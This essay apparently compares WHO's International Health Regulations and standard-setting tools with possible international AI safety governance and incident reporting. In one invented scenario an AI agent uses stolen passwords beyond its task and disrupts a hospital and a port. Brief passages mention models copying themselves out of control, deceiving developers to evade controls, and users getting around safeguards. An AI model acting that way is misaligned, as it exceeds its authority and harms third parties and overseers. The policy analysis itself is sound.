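After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which might include screening travellers as they leave an affected country. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. States do not have to follow them, and the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* confirms that the 2024 amendments did not change this.

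The World Health Assembly adopted those amendments on 1 June 2024 in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). They took effect in September 2025, though not for the United States, which had rejected them. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a PHEIC that meets four further conditions. A communicable disease must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. The new level gives WHO hardly any new powers and is mainly a way to warn governments that an emergency is worse than other PHEICs.

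### The record from SARS to Ebola

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, first appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. WHO received its first official report from China the following February, after rumours had reached it. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. More than 8,000 people fell ill and 774 died.

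China had not broken the reporting rules. The 1969 regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever (Villarreal, 2022, *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State*). According to *Post pandemic reform discussions in international health law* (2024), the failings during SARS led to the 2005 revision, which replaced the short list with the four questions and gave WHO the right to use unofficial sources. Such sources had proved valuable during SARS, when a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists in April 2003 that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted.

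In the West African Ebola epidemic, the longer delay occurred within WHO. WHO announced the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior officials had worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, but most of the foreign money and staff arrived after August.

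WHO learned of Covid-19 early but struggled to get details. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and got it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline in the rules. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly over whether to declare an emergency, so Tedros waited. He declared one on 30 January, by which time the virus had reached 18 other countries.

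An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020. The panel was at least as critical of governments, many of which spent February waiting to see what would happen. Some ignored the emergency declaration, which had legal effect, and took the outbreak seriously only after 11 March, when Tedros called it a pandemic, a term with no legal effect.

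Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a continental emergency on 13 August 2024, and WHO declared it a global one the next day. The one-day difference hardly mattered, since both declarations came long after the Democratic Republic of the Congo had begun reporting record numbers of cases. But a regional body that can declare emergencies itself gives an affected region a second way to raise the alarm.

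WHO was much faster in 2026. On 5 May it heard that an unknown illness was killing people in Ituri, a province of the DRC. The dead included four health workers who had died within four days. The first tests for Ebola were negative because the usual equipment cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, the species responsible. A national laboratory identified it on 15 May, and Uganda confirmed a case the same day. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May, by which time there were 80 suspected deaths in Ituri. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026) explains how the outbreak met each part of the definition.

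This was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met two days later and agreed. On the day of the declaration, WHO was still following up with both countries about their official notifications (WHO, 2026). It mattered more that their health ministries had talked to WHO openly.

In the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the DRC, WHO declared an emergency 12 days after its first alert, compared with 30 days for Covid-19 and at least 138 for Ebola in 2014. The epidemic still became the second largest Ebola epidemic on record by August (杨, *WHO warns DRC Ebola epidemic poses high risk of further spread*, 2026). By 17 November there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The fast declaration may have limited the harm, but it could not make up for the roughly three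 weeks the virus had spread before anyone identified it, the lack of an approved vaccine, or the fighting that kept health workers out of many areas.

### Why governments delay, and what a single alarm costs

Villarreal gives three reasons why governments hold back information. They fear looking incompetent, some are not used to being open even at home, and they expect other countries to overreact. The last worry dates back to at least 1893, when delegates at that year's sanitary conference wanted to limit the commercial harm that reports of disease could cause. It is also realistic. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

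A simple model shows what would make reporting worthwhile. Suppose that reporting costs a government *L* in lost trade and travel but brings foreign help worth *A*. If it conceals the outbreak, others find out with probability *p*, and it then loses *L* plus a further amount *R* for having lied. Reporting is cheaper when

*L − A < p × (L + R)*

If *L* is $1 billion, *R* is $0.5 billion and the government gets no help, it gains from reporting only if the chance of exposure is above 67%. Help worth $0.4 billion lowers that threshold to 40%. The model leaves out the damage from the outbreak itself, which grows while the government waits, but officials may hope that the outbreak will fade on its own.

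Several parts of the IHR make sense in these terms. Unofficial reports raise *p*, foreign experts and supplies raise *A*, and WHO's advice against closing borders is meant to lower *L*. In May 2026 WHO said that such closures "have no basis in science" and push travellers to unmonitored crossings. But the advice is not binding, so a government cannot count on others to follow it.

The alarm raises *L*, because the whole world hears it at once. This is one reason officials hesitate to declare an emergency. Until the 2024 amendments, an event either was a PHEIC or was not, so a committee that was worried but unsure had no formal way to say so. In January 2020, committee members suggested an intermediate level of alert. The United States later proposed one too, but the amendments added a level above the PHEIC and none below it.

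WHO has partly worked around this by publishing graded risk assessments. Its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) rated the risk as very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and its region, and low for the rest of the world, and gave each group different recommendations. An official in Peru could see that the emergency was real but required only modest preparation there. An AI body could use graded warnings from the start.

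### An invented AI incident

Suppose a developer in country A sells an AI agent that companies use to maintain their computer networks. On Monday it releases an update. On Tuesday a shipping company in country B finds that the agent has used stolen passwords to enter a supplier's systems while trying to finish a routine task. By Wednesday a hospital in country C has lost access to patient records and postponed operations, and a port in country D has stopped unloading ships. Nobody has died. Only the developer's logs show that the same update caused all three incidents.

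Officials applying the questions from Annex 2 would get the following answers:

| Question | Answer | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Probably yes, because of the hospital | Thresholds for harm to people, essential services and property |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Yes | A record of how such agents normally behave |
| Could it spread internationally? | It already has | A different question, about whether the failure can recur elsewhere and who can stop it |
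| Could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? | Possibly, if governments block the agent | Minor changes, to cover bans on software and services |

The incident would clearly be reportable. The question about seriousness would serve much the same purpose for AI, but it needs new thresholds. The question about unusual events is harder to use. Health officials know roughly how many people die of pneumonia in a normal January, but nobody has comparable figures for AI agents, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. One substitute would be to compare an incident with the developer's own safety report. If the developer's tests did not find that the agent would use stolen passwords, the behaviour is unexpected.

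The question about spread needs the most rewriting. Bundibugyo virus takes 2 to 21 days to cause symptoms and travels with people, so there is time to find cases before they multiply. A popular AI model may be in use in a hundred countries within hours of release, so the answer would almost always be yes. Under the two-out-of-four rule, one more yes would then trigger a report. Even a harmless but surprising bug would qualify, and officials would soon have too many reports to read.

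A better rule would require actual or potential serious harm and a yes to at least one other question. The question about spread could then distinguish between a faulty update that a developer can withdraw from its own servers in minutes and a model that it cannot recall because people have already downloaded the files.

The list of diseases that states must always report would be easy to adapt to AI. An AI version might include the theft of a frontier model, a model copying itself outside its developer's control, or strong evidence that a model helped someone who was trying to make a pathogen. States would have to report even a single case, as they do with smallpox.

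The IHR place the duty to report on the state where the event occurs. In the invented incident, that could mean the developer's country, the countries with the damage, or wherever the servers are. It makes sense to give the duty to the first two. Country A should report because it has legal authority over the developer and can demand its logs. Countries B, C and D should report what they see, as states already do when they find an imported case of a disease. Relying on country A alone would be risky, since its government may want to protect a successful company.

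The developer would need a duty to tell its own government first. Its incentives are similar to those of a government with an outbreak, but outsiders are less likely to find out. In the model above, with a 10% chance of exposure and no help offered, the extra loss from being caught would have to exceed nine times the loss from reporting for reporting to be in the developer's interest.

### AI reporting laws

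Several laws already require developers to report some incidents:

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
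| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who chooses to use it | None |

California's ordinary reporting deadline is longer than WHO took in 2026 to go from its first alert to declaring a global emergency. A developer may need two weeks to work out why a model failed, but it can usually report within a day that something has gone wrong. The IHR allow for this by requiring a quick first notification and then regular updates.

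The definitions matter more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. So does harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The invented incident might meet none of these conditions, in which case the developer would not have to report it to California, even though it shut down a port and disrupted a hospital.

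The EU rules would be more likely to cover it, provided the model was on the EU market. Under the code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, a first report is due within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Deaths may have a longer deadline than infrastructure disruption because it can take longer to establish that an AI model contributed to a death than that a port has stopped working.

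The OECD's 2025 framework is a common reporting form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory for anyone who uses it. It would help an official in Nairobi read a report written in Sacramento, but neither it nor the two American laws require California to send the report to Kenya. A body modelled on WHO would fill that gap by having each government name an office that can be reached at all hours and passes on serious reports, as the IHR already require for disease.

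### Incident counts and how widely systems are used

Once the reports arrive, someone has to make sense of them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* argues that incident databases are more useful when combined with information on how widely people use a system, what incentives they have to report, and expert judgement. The reason is that a count mixes together three things:

*reported incidents = incidents per use × number of uses × share of incidents reported*

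The paper's two case studies are self-driving cars and deepfakes. Cars are the easier case because companies can count the miles driven. Suppose a fleet has 20 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 40 crashes in 40 million miles the next. The number of crashes has doubled, but the rate has fallen from two per million miles to one. Reporting can still distort comparisons. American regulators require companies to report many minor crashes involving automated cars, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper, so a direct comparison would make the automated cars look worse than they are.

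Little is known about how often deepfakes are used or what share of cases is reported, because people can make them on their own computers and victims may be ashamed or never find out. If complaints triple after a news story, there may be more deepfakes or just more people who know where to complain. Health agencies deal with similar gaps by surveying or blood-testing a sample of the population. Surveys work for deepfakes too. The UN Scientific Panel's figure for children targeted with sexualised deepfakes came from surveys rather than counts of complaints.

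Frontier models fall between the two cases. Developers know how many hours their agents run and in which countries, but have commercial reasons to keep this secret. An AI body could ask for ranges instead of exact figures. Without at least these ranges, officials will have trouble interpreting the first year of reports under New York's law, because a new duty to report raises the number of reports even if nothing has become more dangerous.

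Villarreal notes that no health system detects every case of a disease, and that many deliberately don't try. Some countries track flu by having a selected group of clinics report all their cases. An AI body could similarly recruit a few hundred hospitals, banks and other heavy users of AI agents to report every failure, however small. This would give a rough rate for ordinary failures much sooner than waiting for every company to cooperate would.

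Rates are much less useful for rare disasters. If an AI model has helped someone release a pathogen, experts need to examine the case at once, as they would a case of smallpox, even if millions of people used the model harmlessly that week.

### Do governments need an AI emergency plan?

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues considered how the US government would handle an AI model escaping its developer's control, a foreign power stealing a model, and users getting around safeguards to develop a biological weapon. They argued for finding problems earlier and planning the response before an emergency begins. An international plan would also settle which governments to call, who would contact the developer, and what the developer might be asked to do.

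Sceptics can reply that existing law already covers most of this. Hospitals and ports in the EU must warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant cyber incident, whether or not AI caused it. Governments also have criminal law and emergency powers. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, the IHR would apply in full, because they cover disease "irrespective of origin or source". Since the 2024 amendments, WHO must immediately pass on any notification that falls within the competence of another intergovernmental organisation. It could pass notifications to an AI body if governments gave one a relevant role.

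The sceptics are right that WHO should lead the response to an epidemic that began with AI. An AI body should only help to establish which model was involved and whether others could misuse it in the same way. The sceptics are also right that countries C and D would probably hear about the damage in the invented incident, but each would see a separate intrusion. Existing cyber networks might eventually connect the two. The developer could connect them almost immediately if someone knew to ask, but country C may have no right to see the developer's logs and may not even know whom to call.

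This gap is fairly narrow, and a short plan could fill most of it. Governments would keep a list of contacts at every frontier developer and national cyber agency. They would agree on a few requests to make in the first hours, such as preserving logs, suspending an update and cancelling an agent's passwords. They would also need a severity scale, so that a warning about one faulty agent did not sound like a warning about all AI.

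Scales can also mislead. Nuclear regulators use one with seven levels, and Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then 5, and a month later at 7. The early ratings understated how serious the accident was. An AI body should publish how confident it is in each rating and when it will review that rating.

Emergency powers would be harder to justify. A government could use a vague "AI emergency" to shut down a foreign competitor or a service that its critics rely on. The limits on WHO's emergency declarations are a good precedent, since its recommendations expire after three months and leave the decision to each state. A plan that only speeds up information sharing and requests would carry much less risk of abuse than one that lets an international official order a shutdown.

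Written plans can also give false confidence. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an assessment by researchers, ranked the United States first in the world for pandemic preparedness. Within a year, the country had one of the highest Covid-19 death tolls. Governments could test an AI plan cheaply by acting out an incident like the one above with real officials and developers, and timing how long a call from the port takes to reach the engineer who can withdraw the update.

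## Minimum requirements and how they gain force

Unlike expert reports, standard tests and warnings, minimum requirements (the third meaning of "baseline") are supposed to oblige a developer to act. WHO has helped to set minimum requirements for cigarette packets, food and medicines, but it can rarely impose them itself. Others, such as trade tribunals or large buyers, have usually given them force.

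### Treaties, regulations and recommendations

WHO's constitution gives the World Health Assembly three legal tools:

| Tool | How a state becomes bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty (Article 19) | The Assembly adopts it by a two-thirds vote, and each state then decides whether to join | Tobacco convention (2003), Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
| Regulation (Articles 21 and 22) | It binds every member that does not reject it before a deadline | Rules on classifying diseases (1948), International Health Regulations (1951, under an earlier name) |
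| Recommendation (Article 23) | It never does | Code on marketing baby formula (1981), most other WHO advice |

The Assembly has rarely used the first two tools. It has adopted two treaties in more than seventy-five years, and states could not sign one of them, the Pandemic Agreement, until they had negotiated an annex on sharing pathogen samples. It has made regulations on only two subjects, although Article 21 also lets it regulate diagnostic methods and the safety, purity, potency and labelling of medicines in international trade.

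Regulations are the most unusual tool because they bind every member state that does not object, even if its parliament never considers them. This helps to explain how the IHR came to cover almost every country. An AI body with the same power could revise a testing rule without waiting for 190 ratifications. But WHO's founders limited the power to five technical subjects, and governments would probably be at least as careful with AI.

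The tobacco convention requires its more than 180 parties to put health warnings on at least 30% of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet, restrict advertising and protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces. Parties report on their progress, but nobody can fine them for failing to comply. It does not bind the United States, which signed but never ratified it, or Indonesia, one of the largest cigarette markets, which never joined.

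In 2019 Hoffman and colleagues found that global cigarette consumption had fallen no faster after 2003 than before. Compared with earlier trends, consumption dropped in rich countries and rose in poorer ones. In 2017 Gravely and colleagues found that, across 126 countries, smoking fell by about 1.6 percentage points more for each of the convention's main measures that a government had fully adopted. This is a correlation, and governments that pass strict laws may have populations that were already quitting. Still, the two findings are consistent if the measures work but signing the treaty does not ensure that governments adopt them.

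The convention has also protected governments that do act. When Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet, the tobacco company Philip Morris sued it under an investment treaty. The tribunal ruled for Uruguay in 2016 and accepted that a small country could rely on the evidence behind the convention instead of commissioning its own studies. A country with few AI experts might need similar protection if a developer challenged its rules.

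Recommendations can become national law too. In 1981 WHO's Executive Board proposed the code on baby formula as a recommendation rather than a regulation, and the Assembly adopted it, with only the United States voting against. This gave campaigners a specific text to press for, which legislators could copy. By 2024 about three quarters of countries had written at least some of the code into law, though far fewer had adopted most of it.

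### Food standards and the beef hormones dispute

The Codex commission, which WHO runs with the UN's food agency, publishes food standards, including limits on pesticide residues and additives. Countries don't have to adopt them, but the standards became much more important in 1995, when the new World Trade Organization (WTO) brought in an agreement on food safety measures. Under it, a country whose rules conform to Codex is presumed to comply with trade law. A country can set stricter rules if it has a scientific justification.

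In the 1980s the European Community banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. American and Canadian farmers who used the hormones lost sales. In July 1995 the Codex commission voted by 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, for standards that treated several of the hormones as safe when farmers used them properly. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO.

In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges held that Europe could seek more protection than Codex offered, but had to base its ban on a risk assessment. Europe had cited work by IARC, WHO's cancer agency, showing that the hormones could cause cancer. The judges found this too general, because it identified a hazard but did not assess the risk from the residues people eat in meat from treated cattle.

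Europe kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States put 100% tariffs on European goods worth about $117 million a year. Canada imposed smaller ones. In a later settlement, Europe gave hormone-free beef a larger import quota. A voluntary standard, adopted by a margin of four votes, had exposed Europe to tariffs for keeping a popular law.

Trade law uses Codex standards only against rules that are too strict. If a country sets no limit on hormones, exporters have no reason to complain. Codex standards therefore work more like a level above which governments must justify their rules than like a legal minimum. Trade law would likely treat AI safety standards the same way.

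### Prequalification of medicines

WHO created a stronger incentive for drug makers in 2001, when it began to check HIV medicines for UN agencies. A manufacturer that wants to sell to these agencies sends WHO its data on the drug. WHO's assessors examine the data, for instance to see whether a generic pill delivers as much of the drug to the blood as the original. Inspectors visit the factory and sometimes the laboratory that ran the trials. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list of prequalified medicines and can later remove it.

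WHO's list of prequalified medicines has no legal force, and each country's regulator still decides whether to approve a drug. Manufacturers care about the list because UN agencies and the Global Fund buy drugs that are on it or that certain trusted national regulators have approved. In 2004 WHO removed several HIV drugs made by the Indian companies Cipla and Ranbaxy after inspectors found problems with the drugs' trials. Ranbaxy then withdrew all its HIV drugs from the list until it had new data.

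WHO cannot enter a country without permission, but it regularly inspects private factories because manufacturers invite it in to win sales. This is probably the part of WHO's record with the most promise for AI, where companies also hold the most important information.

### Aviation and nuclear safeguards

The Chicago Convention, aviation's founding treaty, requires countries to declare where they depart from ICAO's standards. It also requires them to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots, as long as the certificates meet ICAO's minimum. In 2021 the American regulator found Mexico's oversight of its airlines inadequate by ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023.

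Nuclear safeguards depend on inspection. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. As Völkerrechtsblog describes, they also verify the design of plants and take environmental samples, and states can accept additional protocols that allow closer scrutiny. In 1992 such samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access and later built a bomb. The IAEA can detect false declarations, but it relies on governments to act on them.

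An AI body could fairly easily adopt aviation's rule that states must declare where their practices differ from the international standard. A state would report, for instance, that it lets developers run their own safety tests although the standard calls for outside testers. An inspectorate would be much harder to build, because inspectors can weigh plutonium but have no equally simple way to measure what an AI model can do.

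### Which of these levers exist for AI

**Public purchasing.** UN agencies and donors dominate the market for HIV drugs in many poor countries, but no public buyer dominates the AI market. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, far less than the billions the largest developers earn from private customers. Smaller governments could still pool their purchases and buy only from a list of tested models, which would give them the benefit of testing they cannot easily do themselves.

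**Market access.** The EU can fine developers that break its rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that wants European customers therefore has a strong reason to comply. But according to Völkerrechtsblog, other countries have not copied the AI Act the way they copied Europe's privacy law. Developers can also keep products out of the EU, as Meta decided to do in 2024 with new models that handle images, citing uncertainty about regulation.

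The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an agreement on technical standards for goods that generally requires governments to base their own rules on relevant international standards. A robot containing an AI model would fall under this agreement, but a model that people use over the internet is more like a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are looser. Governments can also invoke national security to depart from these rules, as many would for frontier AI.

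Statutes can give standards force by citing them, and some already do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published safety plans how they incorporate national and international standards and industry practice. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, and Europe's standards bodies often adopt international standards. Völkerrechtsblog gives a similar example from telecommunications, where the ITU's non-binding recommendations gain authority when countries put them into national regulations.

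**Insurance.** American fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories from the 1890s, and passing its tests became an accepted condition of selling electrical equipment. Insurers could likewise charge more for AI systems that had not passed a standard test. But insurers could price fire risk because fires were common, whereas nobody can yet estimate the annual cost of AI-assisted epidemics, and a disaster could cost more than any insurer or developer could pay. Insurance is likely to help more with faulty agents that delete customers' files, though even there, several insurers asked American regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

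Citing standards in national law is the most practical of these options because it requires neither a treaty nor a dominant buyer, though the standard has to exist first.

### Standards, pledges and audits in late 2026

The leading developers plan to write minimum requirements themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Geo News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

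The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that reporting by 李, gives more details. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The founders have not decided whether it will run tests itself or how it would share the work with the US government's own testing centre. They do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments.

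Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA works because the law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body they now plan has no such legal backing, and its founders have yet to set out any enforcement powers.

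The White House has instead obtained voluntary pledges. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September agreement, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an outside auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by the end of that month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also internal, so each company could adopt a different minimum.

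The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting hosted by the French president on 9 November 2026, has wider membership but no dates. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states and ten companies and left the text open to others. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

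The declaration's signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models they control and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves room to decide against it. The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and it is plainly right about deadlines and risk limits. But signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which could matter a good deal if those authorities recognised a demanding standard.

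Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Large frontier developers will then need an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York requires, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The law firm Akerman explains that the auditors will check whether developers follow their own protocols. A developer whose protocols require little should therefore pass if it follows them.

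### One testing requirement, from committee to developer

Suppose an international AI body wants every frontier model to undergo independent testing before release. The rule could reach a developer in California as follows:

1. An expert committee reviews the evidence and drafts a requirement. Before a model goes on sale, evaluators from outside the company must spend at least four weeks testing whether it can help novices with pathogens or break into a protected computer network. They must use the strongest set-up they can find and publish a summary.
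2. The body's member states adopt the text as a recommendation. Nobody is bound yet.
3. The developer updates the safety plan that California requires it to publish. It has to explain how the plan incorporates international standards, so it either adopts the four weeks or describes something else.
4. If it adopts them, the promise becomes enforceable, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own plan.
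5. From 2028 an auditor working under the Illinois law compares the plan with what the company did. The auditor finds that the developer released a model after six days because a competitor had just launched one.
6. The developer faces a possible fine in California. Its insurer and its government customers also have the audit's findings to consider.

Step 3 is the weakest because the developer could write in its plan that it "considers" the international standard and arranges outside tests when it judges them useful. Six days of outside testing, or none, would then comply with the plan, and the auditor would have no violation to report. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to meet the standard in their plans instead of only discussing it.

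The million-dollar penalty is also small. A leading developer may earn more than that in an hour or two, so a month's head start on a competitor could easily be worth the fine. Refusing permission to sell the model would be far more effective. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 that would give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet official safety standards. If it passed, an American official could make the committee's four weeks a condition of release, although most of the act would take 18 months to come into force.

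### A floor or a ceiling

Supporters of minimum rules usually describe them as a floor. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora ask the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing frameworks, including the OECD's principles and the G7's code of conduct. Countries could then see the current "regulatory floors" and decide what to build on them. This would be quick because governments have already accepted most of the texts. But the baseline would be as vague as those texts, and it would change little if it only included commitments that developers already claim to meet.

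Critics fear that a weak common rule will displace stronger ones. This can happen by law, when a higher authority bars a lower one from setting stricter rules. The Illinois act reserves AI regulation to the state and overrides local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It can also happen informally, when a company that meets the international standard tells legislators that stricter laws are unnecessary.

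Suppose one country requires no testing before an AI system is released, a second requires four weeks, and a third requires ten. They then agree on six weeks. If that is a minimum, the first two countries must raise their requirements to six weeks, and the third can keep its ten. Under a uniform rule, the third would also have to lower its requirement to six weeks.

The effect on the other two countries depends on how developers launch their models. Under the old rules, a developer that wants to sell everywhere on the same day has to wait ten weeks, so even the country with no law benefits from the strictest law. A uniform six weeks would then leave all three countries with less testing than before. But if the developer launches later in the strict country, the country with no law gets nothing under the old rules, and six weeks is a clear improvement for it. Developers have done both, which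 is partly why the dispute is hard to settle in general.

Companies have a reasonable argument for uniform rules. Complying with many different rules costs money and may not make anyone safer, especially if the rules require similar tests in incompatible formats. Most of that cost comes from differences in method and paperwork, so governments could reduce it by agreeing on how to run and report a test, while leaving each country free to require a better result.

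Strict minimum requirements can also cause harm. Geo News reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Four weeks of outside testing is a minor expense for Google but could be a serious one for a small competitor. 李 reports a similar worry that developers of open models will have little say in the new authority's standards. These concerns are a good reason to keep the largest companies from writing the rules alone and to require costly tests only for models above a set level of capability, but a weak reason to exempt a small company whose model is just as dangerous.

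WHO's tobacco convention sets a floor, and its second article encourages countries to go beyond what it requires. The IHR, by contrast, require a country that imposes stricter travel or trade measures than WHO recommends to justify them scientifically. That makes sense for border closures, which can penalize a country for reporting an outbreak. Testing a model for longer before release does not penalize honest reporting, so an AI rule on testing should follow the tobacco convention. American politics has also moved toward setting floors. None of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

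## Information held by private companies

The International Health Regulations require states to report dangerous events. Governments can do this because they run or supervise the clinics and laboratories where outbreaks first appear. But a few companies hold the best evidence about frontier AI, and governments cannot report test results they have never seen. The member states of an AI safety body might therefore have nothing to report.

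This objection slightly misdescribes health reporting. Many countries rely on private hospitals and laboratories, which must by law report diseases such as cholera or measles to the government. The government is then responsible for reporting to WHO. Governments could also require AI developers to report to them. California already requires large developers to send it regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the developers write these summaries themselves, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests behind them.

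### Missing data on a flu drug

WHO has had to rely on evidence held by a company. In the 2000s, governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu), partly because of a 2003 analysis paid for by its maker, Roche. The analysis pooled ten company trials, only two of which had appeared in journals, and found that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions.

In 2009, reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, began asking Roche for the full trial reports on its flu drug Tamiflu. They got them in 2013, after a public campaign. In 2014 Jefferson and colleagues reported that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Britain had spent £424 million on its stockpile. WHO, which had listed Tamiflu as an essential medicine, moved it to a lower category in 2017.

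The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was more cautious about Tamiflu than WHO was. The FDA could refuse to let Roche sell the drug, so it saw far more of the data, and it did not let Roche claim on the label that Tamiflu prevented complications. WHO had no such power and depended largely on what Roche chose to publish. An international AI safety body would start in the same position as WHO, and few governments could yet help it the way a medicines regulator can.

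### The influenza network and Indonesia's refusal

WHO once got companies to accept binding obligations to it because they needed viruses from its laboratory network to make influenza vaccines. The network has tracked changes in the influenza virus since 1952. About 150 national laboratories collect samples from patients and send some of them to a handful of specialised centres, which identify the strains that are spreading. The centres also prepare vaccine viruses in a form that manufacturers can grow. For decades, countries supplied samples and companies received vaccine viruses free of charge.

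Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than anywhere else. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without its consent. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that poor countries were giving away the raw material for vaccines they could not afford. In a pandemic they might get none at any price, because rich countries had ordered in advance. Indonesia claimed ownership of its viruses under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that recognises states' rights over their genetic resources. It also began talks with the American company Baxter about trading samples for help making vaccines.

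Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples was dangerous because, without recent samples, scientists could not tell whether the virus was becoming better at infecting people or resistant to drugs. Indonesians would probably have been among the first to suffer. But the swine flu pandemic of 2009 showed that Indonesia's complaint was fair. Rich countries had contracts for most of the vaccine. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but the first arrived in 2010, after the worst had passed in many places.

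### What manufacturers agreed to

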